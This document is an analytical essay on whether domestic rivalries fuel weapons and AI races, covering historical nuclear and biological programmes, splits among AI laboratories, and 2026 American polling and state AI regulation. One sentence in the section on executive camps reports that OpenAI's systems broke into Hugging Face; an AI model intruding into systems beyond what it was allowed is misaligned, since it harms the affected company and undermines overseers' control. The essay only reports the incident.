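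Kennedy had some basis for warning of a threat, because the intelligence agencies had given him estimates they later revised downwards. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also boasted that his factories "were turning out missiles like sausages". The CIA's own *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, though the agency had an obvious interest in saying so.

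It's less clear that the missile gap myth changed what the United States built. Kennedy's government knew by autumn 1961 that the gap did not exist, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness and may have found it hard to stop the buildup. But the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted more missiles anyway, and planners could reasonably expect the Soviet arsenal to grow.

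This is probably the best-documented case of party competition feeding a weapons race, and it happened when American partisans disliked each other relatively little. Kennedy and his Republican opponent, Richard Nixon, both wanted to contain the Soviet Union. An election in which both sides wanted to look strong was enough to make the threat grow, even without deep hostility between their voters.

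### Six bombs in South Africa

South Africa's white minority, about a sixth of the population, ruled a black majority that could not vote. In 1974 the government began a $250 million programme to build a nuclear device, and fifteen years later had six bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993, after his government had dismantled the bombs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *South Africa Why Countries Acquire and Abandon Nuclear Bombs* attributes the decision to disarm partly to domestic politics.

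South Africa's nuclear strategy was aimed at foreign threats. The government certainly feared its own population too, but a nuclear bomb is no use against an uprising in a township a few miles from a white suburb. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* describes a three-stage deterrence strategy, adopted in 1978 in response to what the government called Soviet expansionism in southern Africa. The government would first leave it unclear whether it had nuclear bombs, then privately tell Western governments about them, and finally test one openly, in the hope that the West would intervene.

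South Africa faced a real but not overwhelming foreign threat. Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975 with Soviet support, and their number peaked at 50,000 in the 1980s, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. South African forces fought in Angola from neighbouring Namibia, which South Africa controlled. But South Africa's army was much stronger than those of its neighbours, and the programme began the year before the Cubans arrived.

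Isolation is a better explanation, but it was linked to the division at home. The United Nations General Assembly called apartheid a crime against humanity in 1973, and in 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African reactor after the government refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Apartheid was the main reason South Africa could not count on allies, and a country without allies has more reason to want a deterrent. The ethnic division could therefore have led to the bomb without anyone planning to use it against black South Africans.

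The reasons for disarming are just as hard to establish. De Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon ordered the end of the programme. Namibia was about to become independent and the Cubans had agreed to leave Angola, so the foreign threat was fading. But majority rule was also becoming likely, and some American and British officials thought the government did not want the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, to inherit the bombs. South African History Online reports that the surviving records do not confirm this motive and that most participants later denied it. They would have had reason to, since it made a celebrated act of disarmament look like distrust of the next government. NTI also lists the dissolution of the Soviet Union among the reasons, but that came in December 1991, when the dismantling was already well under way.

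If fear of the ANC did matter, ethnic division reduced the danger here, because the ruling group destroyed a weapon that it didn't want its opponents to control. The earlier contest model allows for this, since a government values the prize less if it expects its opponents to inherit it.

### Weapons against one's own people

Conflict with internal enemies explains South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme much better than it explains the country's nuclear weapons. The programme, Project Coast, began in 1981, and its scientists worked on gases for controlling crowds and poisons for killing individual opponents. But the army also wanted protection against chemical attack in Angola, and it is difficult to say how much of the programme would have existed without that war.

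Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, has a general theory that authoritarian governments may acquire and use chemical and biological weapons to protect themselves against domestic threats as well as foreign ones. Many accounts of weapons programmes concentrate on threats from other states. His two main cases are South Africa and Iraq. In an abstract reprinted in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), he warns that ignoring regime security may produce the wrong policies for preventing proliferation and for deterrence. For example, a threat of foreign retaliation may not deter a ruler who expects rebels to kill him first.

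Domestic rivalries explain the use of chemical weapons better than their acquisition. Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988, but by then it had been using them against Iranian soldiers for years. Syria's government gassed its own people in 2013 with weapons it had built up largely to counter Israel. In both countries, a foreign enemy may have been reason enough to build the arsenal, and civil conflict then gave the government another target.

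A government developing a weapon against internal opponents also doesn't need to race. The ANC had no rival laboratory, so the South African government gained little by finishing a poison a year earlier. Koblentz's theory therefore supports the idea that a divided country may pursue dangerous technology, but not that it will rush to develop it.

### Two atomic projects in wartime Japan

Japan's army and navy ran separate atomic bomb projects during the Second World War, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation attributes to animosity between the two services. In Tokyo, the physicist Yoshio Nishina tried to enrich uranium for the army by thermal diffusion, which uses a difference in temperature to separate the lighter atoms. Bunsaku Arakatsu, working for the navy in Kyoto, chose centrifuges, which separate the atoms by spinning.

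The split wasn't complete, because Nishina also sat on a navy committee that studied the bomb from 1942. The committee thought that Japan would need ten years to build one and that neither the United States nor Germany could finish in time for the war. It disbanded in 1943. According to Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum's *Let's Look at the Special Exhibit*, the navy asked Arakatsu to start his project that May, and when he doubted that he could finish during the war, the navy replied that the bomb could be used in the next one.

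The U.S. Department of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) contrasts Japan, which had no central office for atomic research, with the United States, where General Leslie Groves ran the whole effort. The Americans also pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, so running parallel projects was not a mistake in itself. But Japan lacked enough money and uranium for two projects, and nobody had authority over both. Parallel projects improved the odds for missiles in the rich United States, but they can reduce the odds in a poor country. If one well-supplied project would have a 30% chance of success, and splitting its supplies would leave each half with 10%, two independent halves would have only a 19% chance of producing at least one success.

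A single Japanese nuclear project would almost certainly have failed too. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. Japan had little uranium, its industry was under bombardment, and many of its best physicists were reluctant to join. Rivalry between the services probably wasted some effort without changing the outcome. But it also helped the work continue, since one group's discouraging conclusion did not oblige the others to stop.

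### The Soviet programme that had no public opponents

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme just as they were agreeing to ban such weapons. In testimony published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg dates the approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty came into force in 1975 without a system of inspections. The secret programme continued for more than twenty years and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, was by far the largest of its kind.

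*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes plenty of manoeuvring behind the decision to pursue the programme, even though the country had one legal party and no newspaper could question the programme. Soviet biology lagged far behind Western biology, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. Around 1970 he reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee that the new techniques were vital to national defence. Former colleagues credit him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several of them thought he cared little about the weapons themselves.

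Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the Ministry of Defence and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme. Some officials in the ministry thought that the programme had achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Reports that the Americans were creating new germs by genetic engineering would help Smirnov answer them.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks in front of journalists, but the KGB told Soviet scientists that the American programme continued in secret. Soviet military intelligence also often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win funding. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that American intelligence spread false stories about a continuing secret programme, and that these stories may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax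 production.

Scientists, officers and sceptics competed for influence, which could be called domestic rivalry, but their factions were small and secret and did not reflect any social division. If a quarrel over budgets counts as fragmentation, then every government is fragmented and the claim about divided societies cannot be disproved. The more natural reading is that the Soviet Union was a centralised state whose secrecy protected a dangerous programme from criticism. Very few officials were cleared to know about it, and Zilinskas thinks that key bodies such as the Military-Industrial Commission had little part in the original decision. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, took little interest in military details and left them to the generals.

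Foreign threats are also a strong explanation. Soviet planners believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had fought China on their shared border in 1969. Zilinskas suggests the planners could have seen plague or smallpox as a way to kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war. When he and Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the weapons would be used, many named China as the target.

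The evidence is thin in places. The documents remain secret, and the scientists who talked lacked the clearance to know how the leadership decided. The main witness to Ovchinnikov's memorandum, the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, never read it and heard about it from friends.

The consequences of secrecy are better established. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat for more than a decade. This supports the version of the unity hypothesis in which a country looks united because people who might object cannot speak.

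### How much five cases can support

The evidence is strongest for rivalry between organisations. Armed services, design bureaux and scientists wanted money, and they described foreign threats in ways that helped them get it. This happened in both the United States and the Soviet Union, so it doesn't depend on competing parties or elections. Such rivalry doesn't always raise the danger. It produced an extra missile in the United States, but it also weakened an atomic project in Japan and gave the American Army a reason to challenge the Air Force's figures.

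There is less evidence that rivalry between parties drove weapons programmes. Party bargaining helped Tirpitz get his fleet, and an election campaign made the missile gap famous, but the German fleet and the American missile programme both had strong backers inside the state before politicians took them up.

South Africa is the only case we have for ethnic division, and we can learn little from the sizes of its groups. A country split into groups of one sixth and five sixths scores about 0.56 on the polarisation index, close to the average of 0.51 in Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's data. South Africa was unusual because the small group held all the power, which an index of group sizes doesn't measure.

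Five cases, chosen because historians already found their politics interesting, can't establish a general rule. Nearly every large government contains rivals, so we would expect to find some involved in a weapons programme even if their rivalry didn't drive it. Suppose historians would find a domestic rivalry in every case if rivalries drove such programmes, and in 90% of cases if they didn't. Each rivalry found would then multiply the odds in favour of the claim by only 1.11, and five would raise its probability from 50% to about 63%.

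A document in which someone backed the weapon to gain a domestic advantage would be much stronger evidence. If half of the programmes driven by rivalry left such a document, and only 5% of the others did, finding one would raise the probability that rivalry drove a programme from 50% to 91%. The closest thing in these cases is Ovchinnikov's remark about offering one weapon, and Zilinskas isn't sure that Ovchinnikov said it.

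The choice of cases also leaves out countries where a domestic dispute stopped a programme. Sweden had the scientists and reactors to pursue a bomb in the 1950s, and its military wanted one. But the governing Social Democrats were split and kept postponing the decision, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 without having built a bomb.

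## Have splits among AI developers added racers?

Disputes over who should control powerful AI probably created at least two of the leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such disputes explain the other laboratories less well, because by 2023 investors had so much money for AI that new ones would have appeared anyway. The founders left an unusual number of emails, which show that some founders were already worried about a race when they entered it.

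### OpenAI against Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI. If so, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

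OpenAI opened that December. A few months later Greg Brockman, one of its founders, argued that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. On that view, extra racers make the world safer. Musk objected to the leading racer on more personal grounds, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He dreaded a rival's success and not only an accident, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

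OpenAI's founders also heard the opposite argument. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later chief scientist, answered that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI. He didn't discuss whether a new laboratory would make the existing ones hurry.

The same fear soon divided OpenAI. In 2017 its leaders decided that they needed billions of dollars, and so needed a company that could take investors' money. Musk wanted most of the shares and initial control. Brockman and Sutskever told him that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would let him become the dictator. They pointed out that he feared the same thing from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head. Musk broke off the talks that day and resigned as co-chair in February 2018. This account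 relies on emails that OpenAI (2024) published to discredit Musk's lawsuit, so the selection probably favors OpenAI.

Musk had sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026 a California jury found that he had sued too late. It didn't rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, the judge accepted the verdict immediately and Musk said he would appeal. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told each other, but no court has decided whose account of the quarrel is right.

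### How Anthropic began

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. OpenAI (2020) announced that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Their company, Anthropic, raised $124 million in May 2021 and said it would build large AI systems that people could steer and interpret, concentrating on research for the time being (Anthropic, 2021). Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, linked the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion.

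Amodei has since given more than one reason for leaving OpenAI. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said his group believed more strongly than most colleagues that more computing power would keep improving the models, but that computing power alone wouldn't give them good values. The Decoder reports him saying that he left because he no longer trusted the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. By June 2026, in an interview quoted by Business Today (2026), he saw no point in arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

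A *Wall Street Journal* account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, adds many personal grievances. Amodei felt that Altman gave him too little credit. He and his sister Daniela fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. Altman accused the pair of plotting against him, and executives wrote hostile reviews of one another. There was also a dispute of principle. Amodei had considered quitting when Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China.

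Anthropic's founding is the clearest case of a quarrel adding a company to the AI race. When Sam Altman asked Dario Amodei to stay at OpenAI, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Greg Brockman. If Altman had agreed, Anthropic might not have been founded, at least not in 2021.

Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which sell products, from "public-good" companies, which study the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. Anthropic later built Claude, which competes directly with OpenAI's ChatGPT. By early 2026 both companies had valuations above $300 billion and were preparing to go public.

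### Musk's return and Sutskever's exit

In March 2023, Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in some AI development. He started his own AI company, xAI, the same month, according to OpenAI. In April he said he wanted a "third option" alongside Google and the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, as The Decoder (2023) reported. He also argued on safety grounds that an AI that was "maximally curious" about the universe would favour humans because they are interesting, as quoted by TechCentral. This argument is a guess about how a machine would behave, and engineers can test little of it.

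*Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) describes the launch of xAI in July. Kyle Kosic, who had come from OpenAI, said the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities". OpenAI's founders had expressed much the same concern about Google, and Kosic was now applying it to a field that included OpenAI. xAI went on to build the chatbot Grok and is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

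Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. In its launch post, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduces, the company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders said their business model would keep "product cycles" from distracting them, according to Fortune (2024).

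So far SSI has kept that promise by releasing nothing. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that SSI has raised about $8 billion and has roughly 50 employees, but has no model, product or paper. It gives an 8% chance that SSI will show anything in 2026. But SSI may still join the race. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. A deal with the chip maker Nvidia should increase SSI's computing capacity tenfold, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026).

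Later departures from OpenAI look less like ideological splits. Mira Murati, its former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Jerry Tworek, who led work on OpenAI's first reasoning model, left in January 2026 to try research that was "hard to do at OpenAI", TechBriefly (2026) reports. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI founder, went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, according to *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. Moves between existing laboratories do not add racers, though they change the strength of those already competing.

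### Why distrust makes a new laboratory attractive

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with roughly the same reasoning:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, and nobody can stop it.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over everyone else.
3. The people now in front are not fit to have that influence.
4. We should therefore build it ourselves.

Founding a new laboratory can be tempting even for people who know that another racer adds danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to a racer with enmity e. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if a dissatisfied group stays out. If the group founds a laboratory, it has a 20% chance of winning, but the risk rises. The table shows the risk above which the group would do better to stay out.

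| Enmity towards the existing racers | Value of staying out | Highest risk the group would accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 68% |

A group that trusts the existing racers won't accept any extra risk, while one with an enmity of 0.5 would accept more than double the risk. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of a laboratory. It also assumes that the newcomer is no safer than the others, though founders usually believe they are safer.

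Step 3 can also be repeated, because each new laboratory has a leader whom someone else may consider unfit. Musk distrusted Hassabis; Brockman and Sutskever distrusted Musk; Amodei distrusted Altman; and Musk came to distrust OpenAI.

### Money, talent and laboratories without a quarrel

Distrust doesn't explain the timing very well. Musk fell out with OpenAI's other leaders in 2017 but did not start xAI until 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed how popular such a product could be. In between, he said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, so he hadn't lost interest. By 2023, the commercial prospects had improved, which made more money available.

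According to OpenAI, as reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave it under $45 million while it was a nonprofit, and everyone else together gave a little over $90 million. SSI raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, and its valuation then grew more than sixfold, according to The Decoder, although it still had no product. By 2024, an angry researcher with a famous name could find investors who didn't care about the grievance, whereas one in 2016 needed a billionaire who shared it.

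Quarrels among AI developers matter more because talent is scarce. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind would make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed paying each of them $100,000 to $200,000 more a year. Facebook had verbally offered one recruit about $1.25 million a year. People with such offers can leave over disagreements that most employees would tolerate. They also take their skills from another racer, so a split spreads existing talent more thinly as well as adding a competitor. Most of xAI's twelve early staff, for example, had worked at Google or DeepMind.

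Several leading developers did not arise from a dispute over safety. Hassabis helped to found DeepMind in 2010. By Sutskever's estimate, Facebook, now Meta, had 15,000 to 20,000 graphics processors for AI research in July 2017, when OpenAI had 600. The year before, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called the idea that AI was a huge danger "farfetched". In China, Alibaba built its models inside an existing technology company, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it had reasons to support such companies regardless of relations between Altman and Amodei.

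How many racers the splits added therefore depends on who would have replaced the laboratories formed by them. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are five leading American developers. In the contest model described earlier, with a prize of 100, five equal racers spend 80 in total. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had never existed and nobody had replaced them, the two remaining racers would have spent 50. But if other founders had started two similar companies, four racers would have spent 75, and the splits would have made little difference.

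The racers also aren't fully separate. Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI, and Nvidia and Google's parent company in SSI. A company that owns part of a rival loses less if that rival succeeds, which should reduce enmity a little.

### Do safety-minded newcomers lower the risk?

A new, safer laboratory can reduce the overall risk of disaster even if its arrival makes the others hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter. Suppose each existing laboratory would carry a 20% risk of disaster if it won. A newcomer with a 25% chance of winning and an 8% risk would lower the overall risk as long as it didn't push the others above 24%. If commercial pressure raised the newcomer's risk to 16%, that limit would fall to about 21.3%, only 1.3 percentage points above the others' original risk.

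Anthropic is the best example in favor of safety-minded entrants. It reported early progress in working out how small language models produce their answers, and in making models more helpful and less harmful. It also developed constitutional AI, which trains a model to check its own responses against written principles. Other laboratories can use published methods, so this work can help even if Anthropic doesn't win the race. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied precautions to its models' capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within about eight months. They might have done so anyway, and a company can rewrite a voluntary policy, but Anthropic's policy at least gave people a standard to hold its rivals to.

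Calls for regulation are also harder to dismiss as ignorance when they come from a company that sells AI than when they come from outside critics. Amodei told Fortune that he had urged governments to plan for where AI would be in two years and to work on the science of measuring its dangers. Competitors can still suspect him of wanting rules that suit his own company.

The reply is that all of this depends on staying in the race. A laboratory needs recent, powerful models to study the newest dangers, customers to pay for those models, and a strong enough position for officials and rivals to listen. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted his company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. His admission makes the limit in the example above more relevant than the founders' original intentions, though it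 doesn't show that Anthropic has become as reckless as the laboratories it criticises.

Splits can also weaken caution in the laboratory people leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought people were "individually giving up", so the losses had more than one cause, and some of those who left took their skills to competitors. But a company that loses its objectors has fewer people to delay a launch. The earlier experiments suggested that the most worrying racer is united internally and hostile to its rivals. A split can push both halves in that direction, because people who used to argue in meetings now work for competing companies.

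The hostility is real in this case. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he and Altman declined to join hands for a group photograph.

People who most fear an accident and people who most fear a monopoly can disagree about whether the splits helped, even when they look at the same history. Kosic thinks one dominant laboratory would be dangerous even if it never made a technical mistake. The race models mostly leave out this danger. If it is large, several mediocre racers could be better than one careful one, and people can't settle the disagreement just by counting racers.

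### The camps in September 2026

The public camps no longer match the boundaries between the laboratories. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorted executives as follows:

| Camp | People |
| --- | --- |
| Slow down | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
| Shifted | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) |
| In the middle | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang (Meta) |
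| Speed up | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), David Sacks (investor and White House adviser), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (investors) |

Altman has changed his position on AI risk twice. In 2023 he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and told the Senate he favoured regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was arguing that progress would be gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face, he said it might be time to slow down. Musk called for a pause, founded xAI, helped elect a president who opposes limits on AI, and then endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Hassabis also supported the call but said the details still needed work.

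The heads of four laboratories whose founders once feared or distrusted one another now say similar things about the danger, but all four laboratories are still competing. Each now has investors who expect a return, and either thousands of employees or a parent company with its own plans, so a founder's change of heart doesn't take the laboratory out of the race. Public statements are also easy to make, and Altman's record is a reason to wait for action before believing them.

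Investors also fund companies outside their own camp. Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, whose leaders the newspaper places in the "speed up" camp, have invested in SSI, a company whose founder left OpenAI in a dispute about safety.

### How to estimate the number without the splits

Investors' records would be the most useful evidence of whether the splits added racers. If the people who funded Anthropic and xAI had been ready to back any credible team, somebody would probably have formed one without the quarrels. If they invested only because they trusted Amodei or Musk, or shared their fears, the quarrels mattered more. Anthropic's first two rounds look more like the second case. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about AI risk, led the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, led the second and much larger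 round in 2022. The big investments from Google and Amazon, which had ordinary commercial reasons, came later.

Researchers could also compare disputes that ended in a departure with those that ended in a compromise. OpenAI's leaders came close to accepting Musk's terms in September 2017, and a few months later Musk proposed that OpenAI join Tesla. Either arrangement might have kept Musk and OpenAI on one team, although Amodei might then have left sooner. Large companies have presumably settled many similar disputes that never became public, so a list of only the famous splits exaggerates how often distrust produces a new lab.

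Other industries offer a baseline for how often employees leave to start rivals when the fate of humanity is not at issue. Eight employees left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957, largely because they couldn't stand their boss, and founded Fairchild, whose own staff later founded Intel and many other chip makers. If AI researchers leave to start rivals no more often than chip engineers did, after allowing for the money available, then fear of the wrong people controlling AI has probably changed what founders say more than how many laboratories exist. A clearly higher rate, especially before 2022 when money was scarcer, would support the view that ideological distrust increased the number of racers.

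## Do political divisions make governments push AI harder?

Political divisions affect who regulates AI and how leaders argue about it, but they don't seem to be the main reason why the United States, China and the European Union promote it. The domestic mechanisms described earlier lead to three predictions about AI policy:

1. If hostile partisans want a powerful technology before their opponents get it, partisan hostility should raise support for speed.
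2. If regions gain from local projects but share the dangers, they should compete for AI companies by offering laxer terms.
3. If a foreign opponent helps the leaders of a divided country, they should use one to defeat domestic calls for caution.

### Do American partisans want more speed?

Politico commissioned a survey of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 presidential vote.

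| Answer | All | Trump voters | Harris voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| There is a significant risk of it | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| There is a moderate risk of it | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 22% | 16% | 13% |

News reports added the first three rows and said that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. That total includes the 26% who saw only a moderate risk. The same total is 61% for Trump voters and 72% for Harris voters, so the two groups differ somewhat about the danger. They differ more about a pause, which Harris voters preferred by 30 points and Trump voters by only 4.

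The poll also asked whether slowing down was acceptable if it might mean falling behind other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's summary that respondents were split and that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead.

Other surveys also found that the parties disagreed most about foreign rivals. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56% of people over 64 saying so and 26% of those under 30. In May, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

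Democrats and Republicans may also have moved apart on whether AI is developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found at the start of June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that by October about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. President Trump had argued against a slowdown, saying China would gain from it, and some Republicans may have followed him. But different pollsters asked the two questions in different words, which could explain part of the change.

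Before AI became a campaign issue, party seemed to matter less. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) found in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation. Once they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age, party identity had no significant effect. Adjusting for ideology may hide some of the division, though, because ideology and party overlap so much in the United States.

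The wording of poll questions matters too. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a 2024 survey by a group that campaigns for caution, in which 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over being first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. A plainer question gave a similar result in December 2025. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage risks, and two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

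The surveys fit poorly with the first prediction, that hostility to the other party makes people want faster AI development. If it did, Democrats who loathe Trump should want speed as much as Republicans who loathe Democrats. Those Democrats may instead fear what his government would do with powerful AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI well. However, these surveys compare parties and don't measure hostility. A direct test would ask people how they feel about the other party and check whether those who dislike it most also most want faster development.

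Some people at opposite ends of American politics also favour restraint on AI. In September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same event in Washington, "The Pro-Human Assembly". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* also cites a poll in which about 60% of voters, whatever their party, supported limits on new data centres, which house the computers AI needs.

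Sanders and Bannon disagree about China. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Sanders wanted Trump to agree on a pause with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Bannon wanted to begin with sanctions depriving China of American AI hardware, and to remove Chinese scientists from American research centres. People who agree that their own country should slow down can therefore still want opposite policies towards its rival.

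### Do American states offer laxer rules?

American states have fought the federal government over AI rules more than they have undercut each other. All fifty considered AI legislation in 2025, and 38 adopted about 100 measures, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which wants one national standard, counted 131 new state AI laws that year.

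Since 2025, politicians and officials in Washington have tried several ways to override these laws:

- In July 2025 a large tax and spending bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.
- In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
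- In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard to Congress.
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal regulation can override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.
- In the same month, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and the reporting of incidents.

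None of this had produced a federal statute by late November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Colorado weakened its AI rules in May 2026, when it replaced a broad 2024 law with one based on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado made the change after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued, so it looks more like a response to pressure from a company and from Washington than an attempt to lure business from Utah.

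Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA, a tech trade group, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The states' resistance is also bipartisan. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the ten-year ban. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

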